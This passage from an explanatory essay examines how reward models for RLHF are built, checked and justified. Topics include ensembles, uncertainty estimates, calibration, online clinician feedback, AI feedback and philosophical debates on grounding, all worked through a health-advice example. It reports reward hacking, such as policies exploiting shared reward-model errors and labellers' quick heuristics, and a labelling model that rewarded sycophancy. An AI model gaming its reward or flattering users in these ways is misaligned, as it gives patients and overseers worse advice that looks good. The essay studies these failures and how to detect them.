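| | Three scores | Mean | Spread | Mean minus spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Long answer | 0.4, 2.6, 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The long answer's mean score is 0.8 points higher than A's, but A scores higher on both cautious measures. With β at 0.1, the best policy for the mean would multiply the long answer's probability relative to A's by about 3,000, while the best policy for the mean minus the spread would divide it by about 150. The ranking depends on what multiple of the spread the developer subtracts. If she subtracts only half the spread, the long answer still scores higher. The comparisons don't determine which multiple she should use.

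She also has to put the three models on a common scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so one model might add 5 points to every answer about coughs. The spread would then be large even if all three models agreed about which answers are better. Adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero removes most of this arbitrary difference. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial but often overlooked.

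The system can also use the spread to decide when to abstain. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each answer's score and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. With one spread on either side, A's interval runs from 1.1 to 1.3 and the long answer's from 0.6 to 3.4, so they overlap and the system would not rank the two answers. The developer could leave the pair out of training or send it to a clinician. Abstaining is useful only if the confident predictions are more reliable than the rest, which she has to check on pairs that people have judged.

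### Twenty-five reward models

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), from Google, is the main early test of ensembles under optimisation. The researchers pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

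The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained on one model's scores. Held-out accuracy therefore failed to reveal differences that mattered once a policy was trained on the scores.

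Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more with each other, including on outputs that they scored higher than the other models did. Ensembles of five therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n selection of summaries, outputs chosen by the mean score of such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Using the median or the mean minus the spread instead of the mean made little difference, but using the minimum was generally worse.

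Some faults remained in every ensemble. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour lists. Yet about half of the policy's answers were lists after training on the ensemble's mean score. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to outputs so unlike the comparisons that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way, making the spread of their scores small when it should have been large.

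### Errors that leave no disagreement

A 2026 analysis explains why adding members doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent and there are J models:

variance of the mean's error = shared variance + (own variance / J)

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J

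The shared variance doesn't appear in the second line. If both variances are 1, the mean of five models has an error variance of 1.2, and the mean of a hundred has 1.01. However many such models the developer trains, their average has a higher error variance than the average of two models with fully independent errors of the same size.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Suppose five reward models each give an extra point to lists. Their scores would be exactly the same if lists really deserved that point, so only an outside judgement can distinguish the two possibilities. This is the same problem as with the accuracy rule and the citation rule, but for a whole ensemble.

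That result matters for methods that use uncertainty to control training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that the size of a reward error is bounded by a function of the uncertainty. When the models in an ensemble share an error, the spread of their scores can be close to zero while the error is large, so the assumption fails when the developer most needs it.

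Another approach is to estimate directly how far an answer lies from the judged ones. One method in *RewardUQ* keeps the network fixed and asks how much the comparisons varied in each respect that the network represents. Take again the network that represents answers by two numbers, caution and resemblance to research, and suppose that the answers in each of the 10,000 comparisons differed by one unit of caution and not at all in resemblance to research. With a typical starting assumption about the weights, the method gives:

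uncertainty = √(caution²/10,001 + resemblance²/1)

A plain, cautious answer with the numbers (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.02. The long answer, with the numbers (0.5, 4), has an uncertainty of 4, even if every member of an ensemble would give it the same high score. But the method works only if the network represents research-like text separately from features that did vary in the comparisons. It also can't show whether an unfamiliar answer is bad.

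*RewardUQ* compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and a technique that randomly switches off parts of one network. The researchers trained on three collections of comparisons and tested on RewardBench. The distance-based method did best in most settings, but the model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model helped the methods that keep the network fixed. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately left out policy training, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate would remain reliable on answers selected for their scores.

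### Calibration on a changing policy

To decide when to rely on a score, the developer needs probabilities that match how often clinicians agree with the reward model. If the model gives its favoured answer an 80% chance in each of a hundred comparisons and clinicians choose that answer in only 60, it is overconfident by 20 points. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities and averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that ignores the answers and always gives the overall success rate has an error of zero, but it is useless for ranking them.

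Most calibration tests use a fixed set of answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration while a policy was training on a judge's probabilities. Their judge is a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an added layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. They asked it whether the final answer to a mathematical problem was correct, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results because judges tend to favour one position. They then adjusted the probabilities with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, and kept those numbers fixed during training.

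The policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced 25,600 answers per run. The judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge, built on the same base model, which took its probability from the next word. Throughout training, the first judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not learned to inflate it. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reward came from the answer key.

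The researchers measured calibration against that answer key, not against human preferences. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, but clinicians may disagree about a health answer and change their minds. The result also comes from one training run per reward, in one subject, and the researchers' own company made the judge. It shows that a judge can remain fairly well calibrated while a policy changes, but not that it would remain so when judging helpfulness or tone. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected answers, a conventional reward model gave better probabilities than the judge after the same amount of calibration.

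Even in mathematics, the calibration did not hold for every set of problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, the judge gave its answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. In a separate test on code, answers that the unadjusted judge rated above 90% were correct 74% of the time. Refitting the two calibration numbers on 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. A few new labels from the right domain helped, but somebody first had to notice that the old calibration no longer applied.

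### Going back to the clinicians

Developers can collect all human comparisons before training or keep collecting them as the policy changes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these offline and online RLHF. In online RLHF, the developer repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, chooses some for people to judge, refits the reward model with their judgements, and trains the policy a little further.

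The second step determines how much she learns from each label. The three reward models in the table give probabilities of 33%, 80% and 85% that a clinician would prefer the long answer over A, so a vote on this pair would count against at least one of them. If all three give 50% for two short answers that differ in tone, she would learn little from another vote on that pair.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether to collect comparisons once or throughout training, using a policy with 9 billion parameters. One method collected comparisons of the starting policy's answers, fitted a reward model, and then trained the policy. Another updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, using two randomly chosen answers from the current policy for each prompt. The most elaborate method also attached an ensemble of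 100 small networks to the reward model. It drew 16 answers to each prompt and, from the 120 possible pairs, chose the one on which the ensemble's probabilities varied most. For a prompt asking whether a remark was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The elaborate method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of one-off collection with 200,000. The methods used the same starting policy and prompts, and their reward models were about the same size. Continuous updating with random pairs also did much better than one-off collection, so choosing pairs well accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The researchers also had to add a small positive amount to each training signal, because without it the online policy improved and then collapsed. They project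 a thousandfold reduction with a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

All of these labels came from a reward model rather than people. That model was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it was also used to evaluate the finished policies. Its labels were sampled using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning models already assumed. Unlike people, the simulated annotators could not tire or change their standards. The experiment is good evidence that collecting labels continually can reduce the number needed to learn a fixed set of preferences, but the reduction could be much smaller with human annotators.

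Earlier evidence on choosing pairs is less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which a reward model trained on pairs chosen by an ensemble did no better than one trained on random pairs, and the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because they shared a pretrained network. Sharing a network can't be the whole explanation, since Asghari and colleagues also attached all 100 of their networks to a single language model, although they gave each one a fixed random component to keep them different.

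The developer should still send some randomly chosen pairs, because a search for disagreement can miss errors that all her reward models share. If they all overrate lists and half of the policy's answers are lists, 50 random answers will include about 25 lists, and the clinicians' votes can reveal the error. Having two clinicians judge some answers independently also helps. Afrin and Shihab show that a single outside judge's random mistakes can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the reward models, but that they can be with two judges whose mistakes are independent.

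### When to favour the unfamiliar

Uncertainty should count against an answer when the developer scores it, but in its favour when she chooses which answers to have labelled. The long answer scores 0.6 if she subtracts the spread and 3.4 if she adds it. Training on the lower score steers the policy away from citations, so it stops writing the answers that could show whether clinicians like citations. If a well-referenced answer would be better than anything in the collection, the policy may never find it.

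*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore builds on the principle of optimism, which treats uncertain options as if they were as good as the evidence allows. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly use past comparisons to add a bonus for uncertain regions. They warn that, without it, a policy can prematurely stop producing kinds of answers that few people have judged. A developer of a health system can combine optimism with caution by showing the uncertain answers to clinicians and giving patients only answers with a high cautious score.

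*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset, which keeps the policy closer to its starting model, can make the policy exploit the reward more when it later trains online. A developer who plans to continue training therefore can't assume that starting conservatively will prevent reward exploitation later.

### Scores as predictions that someone checks

Before any clinician had judged an answer with citations, the case for such an answer's score rested on the reward model's inductive bias. With repeated collection, the developer can also test the model's predictions against new judgements. It can record the model's probabilities for 200 random pairs of answers from the current policy, ask the clinicians which answer they prefer in each pair, and compare. Suppose the model gave an average of 80% to the answers it favoured, and the clinicians chose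 those answers in 158 pairs, or 79%. The difference is well within the 5 or 6 points that chance could explain. The model's scores then have predictive warrant for this policy's answers, because it has just predicted clinicians' judgements of them well.

She has to make the comparison before refitting the model. She also has to leave out pairs chosen for disagreement, because they are unusually hard and would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary answers.

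The result applies only to the policy she sampled. Frequent rounds of human judgements with small policy changes between them preserve more of the justification than rare rounds with large changes, because the transfer bound allows the error rate to rise only a little after a small change. Clinicians' votes on new answers can also reveal a fall in quality that the reward score does not reflect, which helps her decide when to stop optimising the policy.

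### Cost, delay and what people miss

Expert judgements are slow to collect. If a clinician needs an hour for each pair, 20,000 labels take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of one person's work. Eight clinicians would take a working day to judge a batch of 64 pairs, so a method that updates after every batch would need 313 working days to collect all 20,000 labels. Ackermann and colleagues cite cost and time as their reason for reweighting old comparisons instead. The developer could also have hurried annotators or a language model label most pairs, but the scores would then predict those labellers' judgements, and she would have to check these against the clinicians'.

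Rare faults can escape repeated checks. If one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous drug, a round of 200 random pairs of answers has about a 4% chance of including one. If training raises the share to 1%, the chance in the next round is 98%. Repeated checks are therefore good at catching mistakes that the policy has started to repeat, provided the developer runs them before release, but they are likely to miss a fault that stays rare and harms the few people who receive it.

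Outputs that people cannot judge are the more serious difficulty. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as answers grow more complex. They suggest that an AI system could help, for example by giving a reason for preferring one answer, which a person then checks. For the long answer, such a system could show the passage behind each reference so that a clinician doesn't have to search five articles. But she could still miss a fault that the system didn't point out.

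Fresh votes correct the reward model only where voters can see what is wrong. If the clinicians don't notice that a reference fails to support the text, every round of voting reinforces the mistake, and checking the scores against their votes would not reveal it.

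## Whether human feedback grounds the extension

The developer fitted her reward model to clinicians' comparisons, tested it on their verdicts, and went back to them when the policy changed. Human feedback therefore seems to ground the scores, but "grounding" can mean several things. It could mean fixing what words refer to, so that "cough" in a machine's answer refers to coughs, or setting the standard that makes a score right or wrong. It could also mean giving someone a reason to trust a particular score, such as the 2.6 for the long answer.

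A claim can have a reference and a standard of correctness without giving us a reason to trust it. If a stranger says that it is safe to wait ten weeks with a bloody cough, the words refer to coughs, blood and weeks, and the claim is false by medical standards, but none of this gives us a reason to believe the stranger. Similarly, if the developer tosses a coin to choose between the long answer and answer A, the clinicians' preference determines whether the result is right, but the toss is not evidence for either answer. Most philosophical work on human feedback and meaning concerns reference or the standard of correctness, so we have to ask separately what it implies about trust.

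### How feedback could connect a model to the world

The debate about reference goes back to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would go from one unfamiliar string to others without ever reaching a thing in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same difficulty arises for language models, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) learned from text. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding. A representation may connect to the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have established in conversation, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the first, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem, because the others link representations to more representations.

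They take two conditions for referential grounding from mainstream theories of how brain states represent things. An internal state has to carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think text can meet the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said and written.

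RLHF is Coelho Mollo and Millière's main candidate for meeting the condition about function. Annotators are often told to prefer truthful answers, and whether an answer is truthful depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives a model the function of producing true statements. On their view, a model that then says something false has failed at its function and so misrepresented the world, which only a system with representations can do. They don't claim that such a model understands anything.

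In a footnote they add that the system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has such a function. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. Suppose a rabbit bolts at every rustle and one rustle in fifty is a fox. Its alarm state is about predators even though 98% of its alarms are false. So even if the argument about reference succeeds, the developer learns only that the states behind the 2.6 may be about medical advice, and they could still usually be wrong.

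The premise about function is also open to doubt. Training rewards answers that annotators accept as true in the time they have, or that a reward model predicts they would accept. In an early experiment with this method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise text (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The models copied whole sentences from the source and did very well in the labellers' judgement, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the labellers' reliance on simple heuristics. Perhaps such training gives models the function of producing whatever passes a quick check.

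Theories of this kind face the same difficulty with animals. A frog snaps at flies and at small pellets. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, so the history of selection seems to fit both "this state detects flies" and "this state detects small dark moving things". Similarly, the accuracy rule and the citation rule both fit the clinicians' comparisons. A history of success doesn't show which description of the success matters, whether the success came from natural selection or from training.

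Coelho Mollo and Millière partly allow for this. After the revised article appeared in 2026, they wrote in a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's representations may be partly or fully "alien". A model may track features that matter for reward without categorising the world as people do. Its states could then refer to something, but the developer might have no word for it and no reason to think it coincides with good advice.

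### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that human feedback doesn't give a model's words reference. On this view, organisms achieve grounding by encountering things that matter to them. A child already knows cats from seeing, touching and hearing them, and the word "cat" attaches to that acquaintance. Theories of function work for frogs because a frog that misses flies goes hungry, so selection depends on the world itself, whereas a language model's training selects for acceptable text. The annotators who check its answers are connected to the world, and the model "borrows its world-connection" from them, but it receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely.

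Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their new circumstances change their language. "Heavy" soon means something different to them in the weaker gravity, and "outside" means a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

The argument depends on the premise that selection counts only when it brings the system itself into contact with what it represents. Cojocariu infers this from the animals for which philosophers developed the theory. Those early examples all involved such contact, but that doesn't show it is necessary, and human knowledge of uranium suggests that indirect contact through a long chain of other people can be enough. Cojocariu could reply that people who learn about uranium from books have already encountered other metals and other dangers, whereas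 a language model has had no direct contact with anything. This difference is real, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model's complete dependence on such chains sets it apart from animals. Whether it prevents reference depends on the theory of reference one starts with, so neither side is likely to convince the other with more facts about training.

The developer doesn't need to settle whether the reward model has reference, because the claim she wanted to support is about how often it agrees with the clinicians. Cojocariu compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the terrain. Such a map can still be accurate, and travellers can check it. Similarly, a reward model whose connection to medicine is entirely borrowed may predict clinicians' verdicts very well. Cojocariu also argues that no test in language can distinguish a system with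 real contact with the world from one that has mastered the language of those who have it. If so, testing the reward model's predictions won't settle whether it has reference, but it can still measure the model's agreement with the clinicians.

The Mars example matters more for trust than for reference. A borrowed connection goes out of date when the world changes but the record doesn't, as with the cough advice in L. A. Paul's pandemic example. Nothing inside a fixed reward model would show that this had happened.

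### What makes a score correct

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), Arai and Tsugawa apply the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism to language models and reject the view that words get their meaning by standing for things. According to inferentialism, the meaning of a sentence depends on what follows from it, what would justify it, and the norms by which speakers hold each other to these inferences. For example, someone who says that a cough needs a doctor's attention is committed to saying that it may be serious. On this view, a language model that handles such inferences properly needs no separate link to coughs. Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based on the models' interaction with people and on norms introduced through mechanisms such as RLHF.

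They reject the rival view, that meaning consists in truth conditions, partly because it would make the language of these models meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that this language is indeed meaningless, because the same words can express different thoughts on different occasions, a speaker's intentions determine which one is meant, and language models have no such intentions. Even if this is right, it is no obstacle to using a reward model, because the developer decides what a score of 2.6 stands for, just as the maker of a thermometer decides what its marks stand for.

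A consensus theory is harder to apply to outputs that nobody has judged. The consensus that makes the long answer's score correct could be either the reward model's output or people's judgement.

A reward model's score does not define correctness, because people sometimes look at the answers and find that they have become worse while the score rose. If the score did define correctness, this overoptimisation would be impossible, since any policy that raised its score would have improved by definition. The score of 2.6 would be correct because the reward model returned it, and no clinician could discover a mistake. If the developer trained a second reward model on the same comparisons and it returned 0.4, that score would be correct too, or she would need some further standard to choose between them.

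An organisation can sometimes reasonably let a procedure define the result. A sports league may rule that a ball is out whenever the electronic system registers it as out, to avoid arguments. A developer could likewise stipulate that her house style is whatever the reward model scores highest. But the score would then replace human judgement instead of extending it, and she would have to defend that choice on other grounds, such as speed or consistency.

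Now suppose people's verdict defines correctness. The reward model can then be wrong, which is what we wanted, but its score is only a prediction of that verdict. Nobody has given a verdict on the long answer yet. The correct score matches what the clinicians would prefer if they read both answers and opened the references. The 10,000 old comparisons are evidence of that preference but don't settle it. Nor does it help that the reward model came from human feedback, since the same feedback produced reward models that follow the accuracy rule and reward models that follow the citation rule. The developer needs other support, such as knowledge of how the network generalises or tests on answers with citations.

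So human feedback can set the standard for every new output but give a reason to trust the scores for only some of them. The same holds if the standard is a medical fact and the clinicians are, in Coyne's terms, witnesses to it. Even a perfect prediction of their verdict could then be wrong.

### Following a norm and answering for it

Schlangen (2022) argues in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* that language is grounded by people holding one another to standards they can argue about. Someone who says "there is a tiger" commits herself to believing that there is an animal, justifying the claim if asked, and withdrawing it if the animal was only a large tabby cat. A program that captions photographs may output "tiger" for the right pictures, but it has only learned to match a pattern in its training data. Schlangen calls this norm conformance and distinguishes it from norm participation,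 which means treating the norm as a reason that one can give, ask for and dispute.

People often have to sort out misunderstandings in conversation, a process called repair. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts at communication by children between 12 and 18 months led to some form of repair. Another study, across several languages, found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Disputes over what a word covers can also reach the courts. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists classify them as fruit. A model trained on botanists' labels would have predicted those labels accurately but given customs officers the wrong classification.

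The developer's comparisons contain none of this. A clinician who chose answer A could not ask what "accurate" was supposed to cover. Schlangen's view is close to the appeal to shared practice that Kripke describes, but Schlangen also holds that the practice is never finished.

One could object that a sufficiently accurate system wouldn't need to participate, because nobody would ever have to correct it. Schlangen replies that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms that researchers could find in the data. There is no such set for a category like "weed", because gardeners disagree and have reasons to. The reply is convincing for tone and contested subjects, but weaker for whether a reference supports a sentence, because careful readers will mostly agree about that.

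Schlangen also claimed that language systems could only conform to norms. Since 2022, generative reward models have learned to write reasons for their verdicts, so a developer could ask one why it marked down the long answer and tell it that the third reference does cover adults. That looks more like participating in norms. But in the research on rationale consistency, o3-mini often reached the expert's verdict while missing the expert's reasons, and the reasons a reward model writes may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

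Schlangen's practical conclusion doesn't depend on this. A system can't suffer the consequences of a broken commitment, so the organisation that deploys it has to take on the commitments. For a reward model, that means someone there must be able to say why the organisation relied on the score of 2.6, and must withdraw the score if the reason turns out to be bad. But a person can answer responsibly for an instrument that has no part in giving reasons or keeping commitments. We expect an engineer to answer for a pressure gauge, and we don't consider the gauge defective because it can't answer for itself.

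### Reliability and available reasons

Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to rely on a source. Reliabilists hold that a score has warrant if the process that produced it usually gives correct results in the relevant conditions, whether or not anyone knows this. Their opponents hold that the person relying on the score must be able to give reasons for trusting it. The two views often agree, but they differ when a reward model scores new kinds of output.

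Suppose a laboratory has checked a mercury thermometer against a standard at every degree from 0°C to 40°C and found it correct to within half a degree. Someone then uses it outdoors in winter. Mercury contracts steadily as it cools, but it freezes at about −39°C, and below that the reading no longer follows the temperature.

| Temperature | Is the reading reliable? | Reasons of someone who knows only the test record | Reasons of someone who also knows about mercury |
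|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | Yes | Strong | Strong |
| −20°C | Yes | Weak | Strong |
| −50°C | No | Weak | Strong reasons against trusting it |

The person with only the test record has equally weak reasons to trust the thermometer at −20°C and at −50°C, although it works at −20°C and fails at −50°C. More tests between 0°C and 40°C wouldn't help her. She could learn why the thermometer works, or compare it in the cold with an instrument that works differently, such as one filled with alcohol, which stays liquid to about −114°C.

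The developer is in much the same position with the long answer. Her test record is the held-out comparisons of short answers. If pretraining happened to teach the reward model what references are for, its scores for answers with citations are already reliable, and a reliabilist would say they have warrant before anyone has checked. The scores aren't reliable if the model follows the citation rule instead. She can't tell which is true, because her record would be the same either way and she has no theory of the network as good as the physics of mercury. Like taking the alcohol thermometer outdoors, asking clinicians to judge some answers with citations would test the model on the cases her record leaves out.

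A reader's comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more complicated causes to a machine changes nothing in principle. This may be right about understanding. But people who read a thermometer don't need it to understand anything, so the comparison also shows that we can have good reason to trust an instrument's readings without attributing meaning or understanding to it.

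*Statistical Structure Failure of Pointing* makes the related claim that better prediction can improve the calibration and surface accuracy of a language model's outputs, but can't by itself make the process that generates them evidential, because that process doesn't pass through the evidence for what they state. This seems true of a reward model, but less damaging than it sounds. A network that gives the long answer 2.6 without opening a reference hasn't examined the evidence, but its score can still be evidence for the developer if she has established how often such scores match the verdicts of people who have examined it.

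One difficulty with reliability is that it depends on how we describe the conditions. Suppose the reward model is right on 95% of pairs of short answers and on 60% of pairs with citations, and one pair in ten has citations. Its accuracy on all health answers is then 91.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%). The long answer is a health answer with citations, so both 91.5% and 60% correctly describe how reliable the process is for answers like it. The lower figure is clearly the right one to use, because we know that citations affect accuracy. If the policy also learned to cite because citations raised the score, the relevant figure could be lower still. On the reliabilist account, the developer wants the score to come from a reliable process, but she has to use her reasons to decide which conditions are relevant.

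We therefore need both accounts. Patients depend on reliable scores to get good advice, and the developer's careful reasoning will not protect them if the scores are wrong. But whether she was entitled to train on the scores depends on the reasons she had at the time. If she trained on untested scores and got a good policy, she was lucky, and she has no grounds for doing the same with the next kind of output.

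The person who asked about a cough usually has none of the developer's reasons. She can rely on them, as we do when we trust a laboratory's certificate, but only if the developer says what they tested and with whom. Schlangen notes that a traditional search engine still allows this kind of reliance because it shows sources with their own reputations, whereas a language model that answers directly removes the link to those sources. The long answer's five references appear to restore that link, which makes a false reference worse than no reference.

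### When a model supplies the labels

Many of the comparisons used to train current reward models come from other models, which raises the question of what remains of human feedback. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles. A language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the principles, and the developer trains a reward model on its choices. In the original work, a model made the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made those for helpfulness. The general practice of using a model's judgements in place of an annotator's is called AI feedback.

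The principles set a standard that people chose and can defend in public, so it can have better normative warrant than the votes of hurried annotators. But a label can still fail to meet that standard, so the labelling model's decisions don't settle what the principles require. For example, the Gemma model that compared answers under Anthropic's constitution ended up rewarding sycophancy, which the constitution discourages.

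Predictive warrant can survive a machine in the chain, just as a factory can calibrate its thermometers against a good copy of the laboratory's standard. Each link adds some error. Suppose a labelling model agrees with the clinicians on 85% of pairs, and a reward model trained on its labels agrees with the labelling model on 90% of new pairs. If the errors are independent, the reward model agrees with the clinicians on 78%:

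0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

The second term covers pairs on which the two errors cancel. If the errors are related, the figure could be from 75% to 95%. It reaches 95% if the reward model disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong. This could partly happen if the labelling model's mistakes are random and fitting the reward model averages them out. Testing the reward model on more machine labels would show 90% agreement in all these cases.

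Shared errors are the greater danger, because the resulting agreement can look like confirmation. Two mercury thermometers can give the same wrong reading at −50°C because the mercury has frozen in both. Similarly, a labelling model and a reward model built on the same pretrained network may both treat an invented reference as real.

AI feedback greatly reduces how far the reward model has to extrapolate. At less than a cent per label, the developer can get labels for 50,000 pairs of answers with citations, where she previously had none, so the reward model no longer has to extrapolate from short answers. The extrapolation now happens in the labelling model, whose judgements of answers with citations nobody has checked.

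She can check it with far fewer human judgements than she would need for training. Suppose clinicians judge a random 200 of the 50,000 pairs and agree with the labelling model on 170. Its agreement on the whole collection is then about 85%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 90%. These 200 judgements aren't used for training, but they support the scores for answers with citations better than the 10,000 comparisons of short answers did. How well human feedback justifies the scores depends much more on which outputs people judge than on whether their judgements are in the training data.

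The developer may still be right if she skips the check because the principles are good and the labelling model is capable. But her reasons then depend on the labelling model's general record, and human judgement has only set the standard.

### Learning norms from live reactions

A stored set of labels, whether from people or models, reflects the standards of the time when it was made. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) study an alternative they call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. They argue that RLHF and Constitutional AI can't provide it, because these methods align a model with individuals, or with an aggregate of individuals, whereas norms belong to groups and change quickly.

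In their experiment, a newcomer based on a 4-billion-parameter model discussed difficult exam questions with two other agents, who followed a hidden rule such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the two agents replied only "No response." If it followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which improved the newcomer's answers. The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules so that the newcomer couldn't know them from pretraining.

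A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten discussions largely failed to learn the rules, even when a much stronger model replaced it. Adding a component to infer the rule and edit the message accordingly helped a lot, but the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

Another test is closer to the problem of the accuracy rule and the citation rule. The community enforced one rule, that responses include a certain symbol. Its members also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", though nobody enforced this. One newcomer concluded that every response had to contain all four. In general, the better a model followed the real rule, the more of the irrelevant habits it copied, and it kept copying them when the researchers penalised this. Components that attended to refusals copied somewhat less.

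The newcomer could have found out which of the four features mattered by leaving out a different one in each of four rounds and seeing which omission led to a refusal. A stored record of the members' messages could not have shown this, because the four features always occurred together. Live interaction allowed the newcomer to test them separately, but the models mostly failed to do so. The developer can run the same kind of test by showing her clinicians the same answer with and without its references.

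The experiment used invented rules and artificial communities with perfectly consistent reactions, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would learn the standards of a real hospital. Wynn and colleagues also hid the rules, because following a stated rule is a different and easier task. But health services state much of what they expect. If a medical body changes its advice during a pandemic so that anyone with a new cough should take a test the same day, a judge that reads the current guideline can mark answer A down that afternoon, whereas a reward model fitted to last year's comparisons can't until someone collects new ones. For standards that institutions write down and revise, consulting the current text seems clearly better than relying on old comparisons, as long as the judge applies the text correctly.

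The advantage is less certain for unwritten norms, because reactions are ambiguous evidence. When patients stop replying to a health system, they may have noticed a mistake, disliked the tone or simply felt better. Enforcing a norm also doesn't make it good. Wynn and colleagues point out that a community can sustain almost any arbitrary rule by punishing those who break it. If patients reward answers that tell them not to worry, a system with excellent normative competence will learn to reassure them. A guideline committee can be wrong too, but it publishes its reasons, and a clinician who thinks three weeks is too long to wait can tell the committee why.
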